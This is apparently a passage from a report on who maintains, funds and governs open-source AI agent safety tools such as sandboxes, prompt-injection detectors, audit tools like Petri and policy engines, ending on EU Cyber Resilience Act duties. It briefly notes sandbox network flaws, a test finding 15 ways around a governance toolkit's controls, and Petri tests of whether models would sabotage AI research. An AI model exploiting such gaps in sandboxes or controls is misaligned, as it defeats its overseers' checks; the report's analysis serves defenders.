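A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components in a product with their versions. If Claude Code's users had had an inventory that named sandbox-runtime, a scanner could have matched it with the first flaw's CVE on 4 December, even for users who didn't know what the library does. Inventories help published notices reach more people, but an inventory would not have alerted users to the second flaw because there was no notice for a scanner to match.

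An inventory also goes out of date as soon as a new product release changes a component, so the integrator has to produce one automatically with each build. The integrator also has to keep the old inventories, because after a case of tampering a customer will need to know which components she was running on a particular day.

A signed release lets users confirm that a package came from someone who holds the publisher's key. This stops an attacker who can replace a file on a download site but cannot obtain the key. Neither a signature nor build provenance stops a trusted maintainer from releasing harmful code, as Jia Tan did with xz. A project with more than one maintainer can reduce its reliance on any one person by requiring a second maintainer to approve each release.

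### Update at once, or wait?

Pinning a version protects a product from unexpected changes, including malicious ones, but it also blocks fixes. Some teams compromise by waiting a fixed number of days before installing any new version, hoping that others will find problems first. The incidents above show roughly how such a delay helps and harms. The table assumes that a team takes every new version directly from its publisher, and it measures time from the same dates as before.

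| Delay before installing | First sandbox flaw | Second sandbox flaw | Package removed after an hour | xz backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 days exposed | 162 days exposed | Installed | Installed |
| 7 days | 44 days | 169 days | Avoided | Installed |
| 35 days | 72 days | 197 days | Avoided | Avoided by one day |

Waiting a week to install new releases would have added relatively little to the exposure in either sandbox case and would have kept out the short-lived package. But those extra days are more dangerous than the earlier ones, because the fix is public by then and attackers can study it. Waiting 35 days would have avoided the xz backdoor but nearly doubled the exposure to the first sandbox flaw. Four incidents are far too few to set a general rule, and the right delay depends on whether flaws or tampering pose the greater risk to a team.

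Waiting also relies on someone else to check the new release. Automated scanners caught the PyPI package and would have done so even if every ordinary user had waited. Freund found the xz backdoor because he was running a test edition of Debian that already included it. If everyone had waited 35 days, the backdoor would not have been on his machine yet and might have been found later.

It makes sense for most integrators to delay routine releases but install security fixes quickly. A team can install a fix sooner if it reads the changed code, which is practical when the change is small, and runs tests such as trying to upload to a forbidden address. It should do these checks even when a release is labeled urgent, because an attacker can write "security fix" in the release notes.

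This policy works only if publishers say which releases contain security fixes. A team that delayed ordinary updates by a week would have had no reason to install Claude Code 2.1.88 sooner, because the publisher did not disclose in a CVE or the release notes that this version fixed a sandbox vulnerability.

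## Who keeps the component working after its release?

Integrators can install security fixes only if someone is still writing them. Even a component with no known flaws needs regular maintenance, because operating systems, agent frameworks and attacks keep changing. An open-source licence doesn't oblige anyone to do that work.

### The work that recurs

Maintainers have to update sandboxes as operating systems and networks change. In August 2026, Docker dropped its agent sandbox packages for a version of Ubuntu Linux that had reached the end of its life. In November, it added a setting for networks that block a newer form of encryption. Eight days later, another release let Mac users remove passwords they had saved before an upgrade. The version number rose from 0.39 on 19 August to 0.54 on 16 November, about one step every six days.

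Policy engines need updates when agent frameworks change. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine from Fudan University with adapters for LangChain, AutoGen and OpenAI's toolkit for agents. If a framework changes how it passes on tool calls, someone has to update the adapter, or the engine may no longer receive them. Microsoft counted more than 20 adapters for its own toolkit. If each framework released one update a month, Microsoft and its partners would have to test at least 240 updates a year. The Fudan team plans to support more frameworks and asks other programmers to help maintain the engine.

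Guardrail models need new training data as attackers find new wording. One developer retrained a small prompt-injection detector that the security company Protect AI had published, and reported the results in Hugging Face's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*. Judging by the reported percentages, the test had 60 attacks and 56 harmless texts. The original model caught 22 of the attacks and the retrained one caught 49, with one false alarm. The gain would probably be smaller on other data, because the training examples came from the same collection as the test examples.

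Scanners need a new rule for each new flaw. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent. One part of it looks for AI software with known flaws, using more than 1,400 rules for over 75 programs. It identifies a program from its responses, then checks whether that version has a known flaw.

Comparing versions is hard because AI projects number them irregularly. For example, llama.cpp, a program for running models, uses build numbers such as b7824, while other projects publish development snapshots with names like 2.3.dev. If a flaw affects every version before 2.3, the scanner has to determine whether 2.3.dev already contains the repair. A wrong answer produces either a false alarm or a missed flaw. Tencent's team wrote code to convert such names into a comparable form, and somebody will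 have to extend it when projects invent new formats. The team designed the rules so that outsiders can add to them, which spreads the work, but someone still has to check the additions.

### What "research preview" commits a publisher to

Publishers don't share a definition of "beta" or "preview". Cloudflare's *Beta Information* tells developers that they can use its beta sandbox toolkit in production and that the core interface is stable. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists sandboxes that customers host themselves as a "public beta" and MCP tunnels, a feature customers have to request access to, as a "research preview".

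*Anthropic Sandbox Runtime* still listed Anthropic's sandbox-runtime as a research preview in July 2026, nine months after its release. The code is in a GitHub account named "anthropic-experimental", and Anthropic warns in the repository that the program's interfaces and settings format may change. Neither the research preview label nor the Apache-2.0 licence obliges the company to repair any version for any length of time.

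Anthropic does have a practical reason to keep the program working, since Claude Code depends on it. The release history fits this.

| Date | Latest version | Versions published so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | 0.0.19 | 18 | Snyk |
| April 2026 | 0.0.49 | 45 | Ecosyste.ms |
| 15 June 2026 | 0.0.55 | 51 | DepScope |
| By November 2026 | At least 0.0.65 | Not given | Grida |

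Anthropic published a version every two or three days in the first seven weeks, and about three a month by spring. The slower pace gives integrators more time to check each change and is no cause for concern.

Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, part of a guide to building agent software, reports an audit of version 0.0.65 of the sandbox. The audit found that Windows support is in early "alpha" and works differently from the Mac and Linux versions. It also found that all commands under one running copy of the sandbox's manager share one set of network rules. Suppose a company runs one agent that may contact its payroll service and another that may only read public documentation. If both use the same copy, the second agent can reach the payroll service too. To prevent this, the company would have to run a separate copy for each agent. Grida recommends staying on one version, reading the list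 of changes before moving to another, and checking whether this limit still applies.

Automatic ratings are a poor substitute for such an audit. Snyk's *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime vulnerabilities*, a page from a company that sells security tools to developers, rated the package's maintenance "Healthy" in early December 2025. The page dated the last commit to one month earlier but also reported no commits in six months, which is a contradiction. It listed 8 open issues, 12 maintainers and 3 contributors. On npm, the registry that distributes the package, a "maintainer" is anyone whose account can publish a new version, so the 12 may include people who never work on the code.

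In June 2026 the rating site DepScope gave version 0.0.55 of sandbox-runtime a score of 84 out of 100, called it "safe to use" and listed no known vulnerabilities. Such ratings depend on public catalogues. The second network flaw in sandbox-runtime never received a CVE, so a site that relied on CVEs could not have counted it against the affected versions.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

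Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw found in 2014, also showed that a widely used security component can have very few maintainers. Days after the flaw became public that April, Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote in a blog post that OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from support contracts and consulting, but its income had never exceeded $1 million in a year. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full time. Marquess thought it needed at least six full-time people who didn't have to look for commercial work.

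Consulting customers pay for what they want, such as a new feature or help with a government certification. Few will pay someone to reread old code that appears to work.

Publicity brought in about $9,000 in donations within a week, which Marquess said was nowhere near enough. Large technology companies then each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a Linux Foundation fund. One company's annual payment equalled 50 years of donations at the rate before the publicity. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and put money towards an outside audit of the code. By the end of 2014, the project had published a policy for handling security flaws and a schedule of how long it would support each version.

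More staff might not have prevented Heartbleed, since a core developer had reviewed the faulty change and missed the mistake. But if a component has only one maintainer, nobody else on the team can give such a change a second review. The funding OpenSSL received after Heartbleed also depended on its fame. The companies that provided the money already used the library and had just seen how much a flaw could harm them. A policy engine with a few hundred users could fail badly without attracting any donors.

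### What happens when a company buys the project

Several agent safety tools have changed owners since 2025. The Agent Security Index labels 28 of its 102 tools "acquired" or parent-owned, but this count includes commercial as well as open-source tools. Its editors check each listing against the vendor's website, and the listings still showed the planned laboratory tests as pending in November 2026. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's PurpleLlama are corporate-owned but don't have the label, presumably because those companies built the tools themselves.

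The index's category for guardrails and prompt-injection filters has 17 tools, five of them at least partly open source. Two of the five, Guardrails AI and LLM Guard, have the ownership label. Two of the five are no longer being developed, LLM Guard and an independent tool called Vigil, whose last code change was in January 2024. A project can therefore lose its maintainers whether or not it is sold.

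Snyk bought Invariant Labs in June 2025, gaining its researchers and its software (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Invariant's scanner, which looks for hidden instructions and malware in the tools an agent can use, is now Snyk's Agent Scan. According to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*, the old package, mcp-scan, now installs the new one. The licence is still Apache-2.0, and development has been brisk. Ecosyste.ms counted 426 commits by 17 people in the year to August 2026, out of 595 since the repository began in April 2025. Issues took about two months to close on average.

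Outsiders have limited control over the scanner, however. In May 2026 Snyk welcomed bug reports but did not accept code from other people. A scan required a Snyk account and sent the names and descriptions of the user's tools to Snyk, whose servers did part of the analysis. GearScope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026) reports that its reviewer, who had no account, could list the tools on a computer but not check them for threats. Anyone may copy the code, but if Snyk closed the service, a copy would lose the analysis done on Snyk's servers.

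The sale may not have caused this dependence, since Invariant already offered cloud analysis with another of its tools, Guardrails. SourcePulse's undated listing *invariant by invariantlabs-ai* describes the response to Guardrails users as "inactive" and says the tool's last commit was three months earlier. Snyk appears to have invested in one of Invariant's tools and done little work on the other.

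**LLM Guard**, Protect AI's toolkit, has 15 scanners for text going into a model and 20 for text coming out. Protect AI confirms that the security company Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of the firm, and AppSecSanta's *Protect AI Guardian* dates the purchase to July 2025. The toolkit's last release came two months earlier. Ecosyste.ms recorded a code change in October 2025 and 33 open issues. On 9 July 2026 the owner archived the repository, so people can read and copy the code but can't change it there. Cankurt writes in *LLM Guard* that Protect AI has also stopped maintaining the models the toolkit uses.

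LLM Guard has been archived, though its MIT licence still applies and the package still installs. But as Ben explains in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, its scanner for leaked passwords and keys won't recognise formats that online services introduce from now on, and nobody will fix flaws in the toolkit or move it to safer versions of its dependencies. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a competing product, but these effects follow from the archiving itself.

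The damage may extend well beyond the toolkit's users. The prompt-injection detector in the retraining example is one of Protect AI's models and appears to be the one that topped the SingGuard team's list of guardrail models by downloads. If so, the most downloaded model on that list no longer has a maintainer.

Another developer has published a fork, described in PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails*, that updates two dependencies with known vulnerabilities and runs on Python 3.13 and 3.14, which the original does not support. Users who switch have to trust a new publisher on limited evidence, because the developer uploaded version 0.3.18 without Trusted Publishing, the PyPI feature that ties an upload to a known automated workflow.

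Promptfoo tests models and agents, including by attacking them. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company behind the tool and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep maintaining the tool and supporting many companies' models. They said 130,000 developers used it each month.

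In April Promptfoo was still under the MIT licence and listed 8,187 commits. A copy from August listed 8,699. Someone else owned that copy and may have added their own changes, but the increase suggests that work continued after the deal. It is less clear whether Promptfoo can stay neutral under OpenAI's ownership, since companies use it to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. Nothing so far suggests that it has become less neutral. Because the tests are public and run on users' own computers, users can check for bias themselves, for example by running the same tests with versions from before and after the sale and comparing the results.

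All three tools kept their licences. An owner can choose different terms for future versions, but people can keep using and changing the versions already published under MIT or Apache-2.0. The new owners could still withdraw their employees' time, and Palo Alto Networks' subsidiary did.

### Vulnerability reports written with AI

Maintainers also have to read reports of flaws, and language models have made these much easier to produce. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. He said that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 described real vulnerabilities, down from more than 15% in earlier years. At those rates, maintainers had to read more than 20 reports on average to find one real flaw, up from fewer than seven.

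Better models create a different burden, because more of their reports are worth reading. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Releases New Claude Sandbox, Security Guidance Plugin* links to news that Anthropic's Mythos model had flagged 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects, and to news that Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports about its products through its reward programme for open-source software. The pause alone doesn't show that AI-written reports caused it.

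By November 2026, maintainers had acknowledged but not yet repaired about 3,000 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had reported, according to the company's running count. If each of the 5,087 reports took two hours to read and reproduce, that work would occupy more than five people for a year before anyone wrote a repair.

AI can also write repairs, but there is little sign that this has made up for the extra reports. If it had, the gap between acknowledged and repaired findings should be smaller. Ecosyste.ms credits 7 of Agent Scan's 595 commits to the coding agent Cursor Agent, though such counts miss AI-written code that people submit under their own names. Anthropic reports that reviewers left 30–40% fewer security comments on code changes made with its security plugin, but this figure concerns flaws in new code, not the backlog in old code. Maintainers also have to review AI-written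 repairs, since automated checks can miss remaining flaws, as they did in the EVOLVE experiments.

None of these figures comes from a project that makes agent sandboxes or policy engines, but those projects are exposed to the same flood, both directly and through the older libraries they depend on.

### Who pays for maintenance

Most of the components described here are maintained by a company's own staff. This is the most reliable arrangement while the company uses the component itself, since a fault would affect its own products. But the company leaves out features that only outsiders need, and it can stop maintaining the component when its strategy changes, as happened with LLM Guard.

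Some companies give away a basic tool and sell a fuller version. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Promptfoo's free tool had all the evaluation features but limited the number of test attacks, and the company used it to find paying customers. Promptfoo had 23 employees when OpenAI agreed to buy it. Investors can put far more into such businesses than donors do. Lasso Security, which sells a commercial guardrail product, announced a $30 million funding round in September 2026. But investors expect a return, often through a sale, and a company that sells support has little reason to help people who don't pay.

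Grants are usually smaller and end after a fixed period. GitHub started a security fund in 2024 with $1.25 million for 125 projects, or $10,000 each. If a programmer costs $150,000 a year, $10,000 pays for about three and a half weeks. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, partly to help maintainers handle AI-generated reports. Split evenly among the 1,000 projects in which Mythos flagged flaws, that would be $12,500 each. A grant of this size can pay for an audit or for clearing a backlog, but not for years of keeping a component compatible with operating-system updates.

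Governments have made larger awards to projects that many people rely on. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund agreed in 2023 to pay €1 million to GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux. Public funders usually pay for work agreed in advance, so an urgent repair may fall outside the contract. New projects also have trouble showing that the public depends on them, although a small team could most use the money at that stage.

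A young safety component probably has the best chance of being maintained if several companies each build it into a product and assign someone to work on it. If one company loses interest, the others still have people who know the code. This requires the publisher to accept outside contributions, and Snyk did not accept them for Agent Scan.

### Signs that a project is maintained

An integrator can check most of the following in an afternoon.

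| What to check | Good sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The last ten bug reports | A maintainer answered each one and repaired the serious ones | Some projects close old reports automatically |
| Who made the changes of the past three months | Several people, preferably at more than one organisation | One person may use several accounts, as Agent Scan's list suggests |
| Support for current systems | It runs on the latest operating system, framework and Python version | It may run without enforcing every limit |
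| Vulnerable dependencies | A new release follows within days of a dependency's repair | The release may have fixed only the flaws that scanners report |
| A test without the publisher's servers | The component still does its main job | Rules or models may go out of date later |
| The publisher's own products | They use the same component | The publisher may not use the features the integrator needs |

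The number of releases is a less useful sign of maintenance, since maintainers can publish every week and still ignore bug reports. A long gap between releases matters more for a guardrail model than for a small program that does one fixed job, because the model faces new attacks whether or not its code changes.

These checks describe the project only on the day somebody makes them. In May 2025 LLM Guard had a new release and many users, but 14 months later it had been archived. Integrators should repeat the checks at least once a year and whenever the publisher changes hands. They should also know in advance which component they would use instead and how long switching would take.

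## Who should control the project: a company, a foundation or a public body?

LLM Guard's owner could archive the toolkit because it controlled the repository, and users had no say. Control of an open-source project consists of several powers, which different organisations can hold. For example, a company could give a project's name to a foundation and still employ every maintainer.

| Power | What its holder can do | What a fork gets |
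|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes | Refuse a stricter default setting that would inconvenience the owner's own product | Full control of its own copy |
| Publishing versions | Decide when a repair reaches everyone who installs the package | A separate package, which existing users have to find and install |
| Owning the name | Decide which software may carry the name that users trust | No right to the name |
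| Setting the roadmap | Decide what the paid programmers work on next | The work of whoever joins it |
| Receiving private vulnerability reports | Learn of flaws before the public does and choose when to announce them | Only the reports that researchers also send to it |

### Why the right to fork is not enough

The right to fork restrains owners because they could lose their users and contributors to a rival version. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, put new versions under more restrictive licences. About a week later, programmers from AWS, Google, Oracle and other companies started a fork called Valkey at the Linux Foundation. Valkey has kept going because those companies pay people to work on it, including some who had helped maintain Redis. A fork without such backing, like that of LLM Guard, has few people to maintain it.

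Even a well-staffed fork lacks the original name. In 2010 many of the people who worked on OpenOffice, a free set of office programs, left to start a fork called LibreOffice. Oracle, which owned OpenOffice, gave it to the Apache Software Foundation the following year. Most of the programmers were then working on LibreOffice, though OpenOffice was still the better-known name. In July 2016 Apache's project announced a flaw that could let a malicious file run code, before it had a repaired version. A patch that users had to install by hand came in August, and a full release in October. Many people who chose OpenOffice for its name probably didn't know that most of its programmers had left.

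### Microsoft's toolkit and its creator

When Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026, it wrote that agent governance was too important for any single vendor to control. It hoped to move the toolkit to a foundation and was talking to OWASP's agent security group, the Coalition for Secure AI, and LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation body for AI projects. It gave no date and did not promise to make the move.

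The toolkit's creator, Imran Siddique, left Microsoft soon afterwards and joined OPAQUE, the company that developed TRACE, according to CMOtech's *Opaque hires Microsoft veteran as Chief Platform Officer* (2026), published on 3 June. In July, OPAQUE (2026) said its own work was built on the toolkit. It listed the toolkit among projects available from a GitHub account that isn't Microsoft's, but didn't explain how that copy relates to the one in Microsoft's account. Integrators should therefore check which repository a package came from, and build provenance lets them do this.

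Microsoft has not abandoned the project. In August 2026 it published *MCP safety & evaluation with the Agent 365 CLI*, an article about using the toolkit with another Microsoft tool. But Rubinlake found in September that one person had made most of the contributions to Microsoft's repository, which had 265 open issues. Rubinlake does not name the person. If it is Siddique, Microsoft controls the repository, but the programmer who knows the code best works for another company.

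Rubinlake also mentions an independent security test that found 15 ways around the toolkit's controls. Fixing flaws like these takes people who understand the code, and changing the project's legal owner would not provide them.

The toolkit had not moved to a foundation by September. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page did not list it in late October either, though Microsoft had not named that foundation among the groups it was talking to. In July, OPAQUE said it expected to give the foundation a standard for identifying agents and two extensions to protocols that agents use, all separate from the toolkit. None of these was on the late-October list.

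Microsoft therefore still controls the original toolkit. Company control has some advantages for users, who get packages signed by a known publisher and know whom to contact. But Microsoft can change its plans without asking them, and its statement in April gave them no right to a say.

### Who votes at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with three projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. In the founding announcement, OpenAI's Nick Cooper said the donation would help establish open and transparent practices. The foundation had 247 member organisations by August 2026 and ten projects by 22 October.

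Membership dues determine much of the voting power. The table lists the Agentic AI Foundation's dues for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Other organisations pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Level | Dues | Role in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight, none available) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate candidates for an elected board seat that Gold members share |
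| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | May join working groups and nominate people to committees |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | None | No vote and no board seat |

The Agentic AI Foundation's eight founding Platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An earlier list of benefits on the foundation's *Members* page gave Platinum members influence over the budget and "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions". The newer list offers "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy. The rules themselves may not have changed, because the foundation's charter takes precedence over the list of benefits.

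In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026), an AWS director who chairs the Governing Board, describes how AAIF makes technical decisions. The board appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member. The committee meets every two weeks to set requirements for new projects and review proposals, and anyone can watch. Members at every level can join the seven working groups, which draft proposals for the board and the committee. One of these groups covers security and privacy.

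Gold members pay more in total than Platinum members but have far fewer board seats. Nalley and the foundation's August announcement together name 21 Gold members, whose dues at the listed rate total $4.2 million. The eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million. In January 2026 the Gold members had one representative on the board, from the online shopping company Shopify.

These bodies do not write the software. Nalley says each of the three founding projects would have its own formal rules for making changes. The donor's employees can therefore keep technical control if they remain the project's maintainers. MCP's lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, still worked at Anthropic in October 2026, ten months after the donation. That same month, Anthropic donated Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions that agents can load. The foundation's project page still linked to the code in Anthropic's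 GitHub account.

LF AI & Data, one of the bodies Microsoft was talking to about its toolkit, publishes clearer conditions on this point. To enter at the first level, a project must allow neutral ownership of assets such as its trademark, web domain or GitHub account. It must also let anyone take part in the technical work, whether or not they pay. These conditions prevent a donor from closing the project's account on its own, but they can't ensure that other companies assign programmers to the project.

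### OpenSandbox and the entry rules

Most of the AAIF's projects are protocols and development tools. The clearest safety component is OpenSandbox, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba created and donated. It runs agents' code in Docker containers (packaged environments that keep programs apart) or across many machines with Kubernetes. It defines a common set of commands for starting and using a sandbox, so a company can use its own isolation technology without rewriting its agents.

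In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation announced that Alibaba had joined as a Gold member (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Ten weeks later it accepted Alibaba's sandbox project, OpenSandbox (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Xiaobin Xu, who heads development infrastructure at Alibaba, said Alibaba did not want a single company to define the project's future. Other firms may be more willing to build on a rival's sandbox if the rival cannot withdraw or steer it alone. Alibaba has no guaranteed board seat, and as a Gold member has no representative of its own on the Technical Committee.

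But Alibaba still has an advantage because it wrote the software. If its employees remain the only people who understand the code, they will decide most technical questions regardless of the foundation's rules. A prospective user should find out how many maintainers work elsewhere and whether they can publish a release without Alibaba.

To join the Agentic AI Foundation, a project's representatives fill in a form, and the foundation's Technical Committee checks the project's status and health. The foundation says accepted projects then adapt to Linux Foundation requirements. Until September 2026, the lowest entry level required successful production use "at a wide scale" and maintainers from varied backgrounds. Surtani (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, describes about a dozen conversations with maintainers whose useful projects were too young to qualify. The foundation has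 since added an earlier level, called "Sandbox", for projects with working technology and some momentum. The name refers to a project's maturity, not to confining agents.

The change helps young safety components. It removes an obstacle that Microsoft's toolkit would probably have faced because one person does most of the work on it. But foundation membership is now weaker evidence that a project has a broad team, so an integrator should check a project's level as well as whether the foundation hosts it.

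Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has started a project called asago. Red Hat says the software will turn a company's written AI policies into safety tests and then into controls on its agents. Eleven organisations are involved, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, universities and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body. The project's published terms list no membership dues, and anyone can take part in governance through GitHub.

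Open participation lets a university or a small company influence asago without paying for a seat. But the project is still forming, and Red Hat's announcement doesn't explain who decides when the participants disagree. Two of the eleven participants, Red Hat and IBM Research, belong to IBM, so a rule that counts votes by organisation would have to account for their shared ownership.

### Petri and the funding of Meridian Labs

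Neutral control matters more for an audit tool than for a sandbox. Competing companies can test a sandbox by trying to reach a forbidden address, and will usually agree on whether the attempt succeeded. But an audit tool's judgements about their models depend on choices that have no single right answer.

When Anthropic first released Petri, it used the tool to test 14 advanced models with 111 starting instructions. Whoever controls Petri chooses the scenarios it comes with and the standard by which the judge model scores behaviour. If the scenarios mostly covered weaknesses that Anthropic had already found and reduced in Claude, Claude would score well even if nobody had tried to favour it. Rivals can read the scenarios and object, but while Anthropic runs the project, its staff decide whether to accept the objection.

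Anthropic says it transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs in May 2026 so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral and credible. The transfer also eases an awkward relationship with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute used an early version of Petri, which Anthropic then controlled, to test Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

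Anthropic's announcement does not name Meridian's funders or board members. If AI companies supplied most of the nonprofit's money, they could influence Petri by threatening to stop, even without formal power over the code. Meridian could address this concern by publishing the names of its main donors and board members, along with its rules for changing the scenarios and scoring. Without that information, Petri's independence from Anthropic is clearer than its independence from AI companies in general.

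Anthropic still has a reason to help maintain Petri after the transfer, because it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and neglecting it would weaken the company's own testing. But Anthropic could also develop a private version and let the public one fall out of date. Users would notice this most easily if Anthropic stated which version of Petri it used for each published result.

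A guardrail model is harder to transfer than an audit tool because retraining it takes data, computing power and specialists. ROOST, a nonprofit that promotes open tools for online safety, worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard and runs a community where users of such models can share policies and test results. However, OpenAI could give a nonprofit the model's name and repository and still be the only organisation able to produce the next version.

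### Inspect and the role of government

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests of AI models, in May 2024. The institute is a public body, so no company can buy it the way OpenAI bought Promptfoo. It also has no AI model to sell, so it has less reason than an AI company to favor one model's results.

Inspect is no longer purely a government project. Its documentation has credited both the institute and Meridian Labs with its development, and Anthropic lists it among Meridian's tools. Neither source makes clear who has the final say when the two disagree about a release. Because government and a nonprofit share the work, Inspect isn't evidence of how a public body would manage on its own.

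Sharing the work protects the project from political changes. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute and concentrated its work on crime and national security. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers are entitled to change an agency's priorities, but people abroad who use its software don't elect them. If a future government lost interest in Inspect, Meridian's programmers could continue developing it under the open-source licence.

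If a government controlled a sandbox project, researchers abroad might hesitate to report an unfixed flaw to it, because the same state also runs intelligence services. A public body can reduce this concern by funding the work and letting an independent team handle private vulnerability reports.

### Could the largest members dominate?

The AAIF's rules give critics good reason to worry. Every member of the Technical Committee represents one of eight companies, several of which sell the agents that the foundation's projects support. A university can propose a working group without paying but can't vote on whether the foundation accepts a project. The companies could neglect outsiders without conspiring, because if an expensive safety test would burden all eight, none may want to propose it.

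Defenders can reply that the companies compete and therefore limit each other. OpenAI would have reason to object if Anthropic tried to change MCP to favour Claude. Nalley says MCP's move to the foundation made it possible for the two companies to develop MCP Apps, an extension launched in January 2026. The evidence for this is weak. MCP Apps launched only seven weeks after the foundation did, and OpenAI had adopted MCP before the donation, so the companies could evidently cooperate without the foundation.

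Competition restrains members where their interests conflict, but it gives less protection to people outside the industry, such as customers whose data an agent handles. Seats for independent researchers on the Technical Committee would help protect them. A limit on how many of a project's maintainers may come from one employer would also help, since a company can dominate a project through its staff without holding a seat on the board.

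### Is donation a way to stop paying?

A company can donate a project to a foundation, receive praise for its openness and then move its programmers to other work, leaving the foundation with only a name and a repository. Security fixes can then be delayed, as they were at OpenOffice in 2016, although many of its contributors had left before Oracle donated it.

A company can also abandon a project without donating it to a foundation, as happened with LLM Guard. Users are then worse off because nobody else can appoint new maintainers or publish a repair under the original name. A foundation that owned the project's accounts could still do both. Donation works best when the project already has maintainers at other companies, which is one reason the AAIF's older entry rule had some merit.

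Donors could make their intentions easier to judge by stating how many programmers they will assign and for how long. When Anthropic donated Agent Skills, Soria Parra said the company remained committed to investing in open-source tools for agents. The statement is encouraging, but it doesn't commit anyone to a particular project. A promise of two full-time maintainers for two years would be much easier to check.

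### Do committees repair flaws too slowly?

If a committee that meets every two weeks had to approve every fix, a fix finished on a random day would wait a week on average, and an attacker could exploit the flaw in that time. A company can decide within hours, and its staff already know which of its products need the update.

The AAIF's Technical Committee handles admission and project requirements, while each project's own rules determine how maintainers make changes. Sensible rules would let a small security team receive private reports, write a fix and publish it without a vote. The committee could review the team's decisions afterwards.

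A company that controls the project may also fail to tell users about a flaw, as Anthropic's handling of the second network flaw in its sandbox shows. A security team drawn from several companies would find it harder to leave a flaw unannounced, because any member could object. But more people would know about the flaw before users could install the repair, and some might work for competitors of the exposed companies. The team should therefore be small, with written confidentiality rules and a deadline for publishing each advisory.

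For Microsoft's toolkit, finding maintainers is more urgent than choosing a foundation. Microsoft could let programmers at two or three other companies accept changes and publish new versions now, while it still owns the name and the repository. If those programmers stayed for six months and fixed serious flaws without help from Siddique, the main contributor, a foundation would receive a project that could continue without Siddique or Microsoft.

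## What does EU law require of those who publish or build in the component?

A sandbox project owner's duties under European Union law depend on whether the owner is a private individual, a foundation or a company that earns money from the software. The Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets cybersecurity rules for hardware and software on the EU market, including products from companies based elsewhere. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report attacks that exploit flaws in their products.

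The Act applies to software that users run themselves. It covers a coding agent that a developer installs on her laptop, but generally not one that she only opens in a browser. If an installed agent needs a model on its maker's servers to work, and the same company developed that service, the service probably counts as part of the product.

The European Commission approved guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. National authorities are likely to follow it anyway. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the Commission will formally adopt the text once all translations are ready.

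### Manufacturer, steward and contributor

A manufacturer develops a product, or has others develop it, and markets it under its own name. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. A contributor, who sends code to a project that someone else controls, has no duties under the Act.

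The roles depend first on who is responsible for the software. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the guidance by the law firm Orrick, the responsible party is whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. A programmer who sends a large fix to someone else's sandbox project is still only a contributor.

The other test is commercial activity. Charging for the software is the clearest case. Publishers also act commercially if they use free software to earn money from another product, or if they require personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Regular releases or funding from companies that use the software do not by themselves make a project commercial. Development by a nonprofit is not commercial either, if the nonprofit spends all earnings after costs on nonprofit aims.

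It is less clear whether donations and paid support count as commercial activity. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list donations above cost and support priced above cost as possible signs of it. The Commission does not consider a donation link commercial activity, even if it brings in more than the project costs, unless donating is in effect the price of the software or some of its functions. It takes the same view of a separate option to buy support. A maintainer who relies on these readings takes a small risk that a court will disagree.

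The special rules for open source apply only to software whose source code is public and whose licence lets anyone use, change and share it. Quarry Systems' agora would not qualify, because its licence forbids reselling it as a hosted service. Guardrail models are harder to classify because the definition mentions source code but not trained weights, so a publisher can't be sure that releasing open weights is enough.

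### One sandbox library, three publishers

Suppose that a publisher puts a library for confining agents' commands on GitHub under the MIT licence and charges nothing for it.

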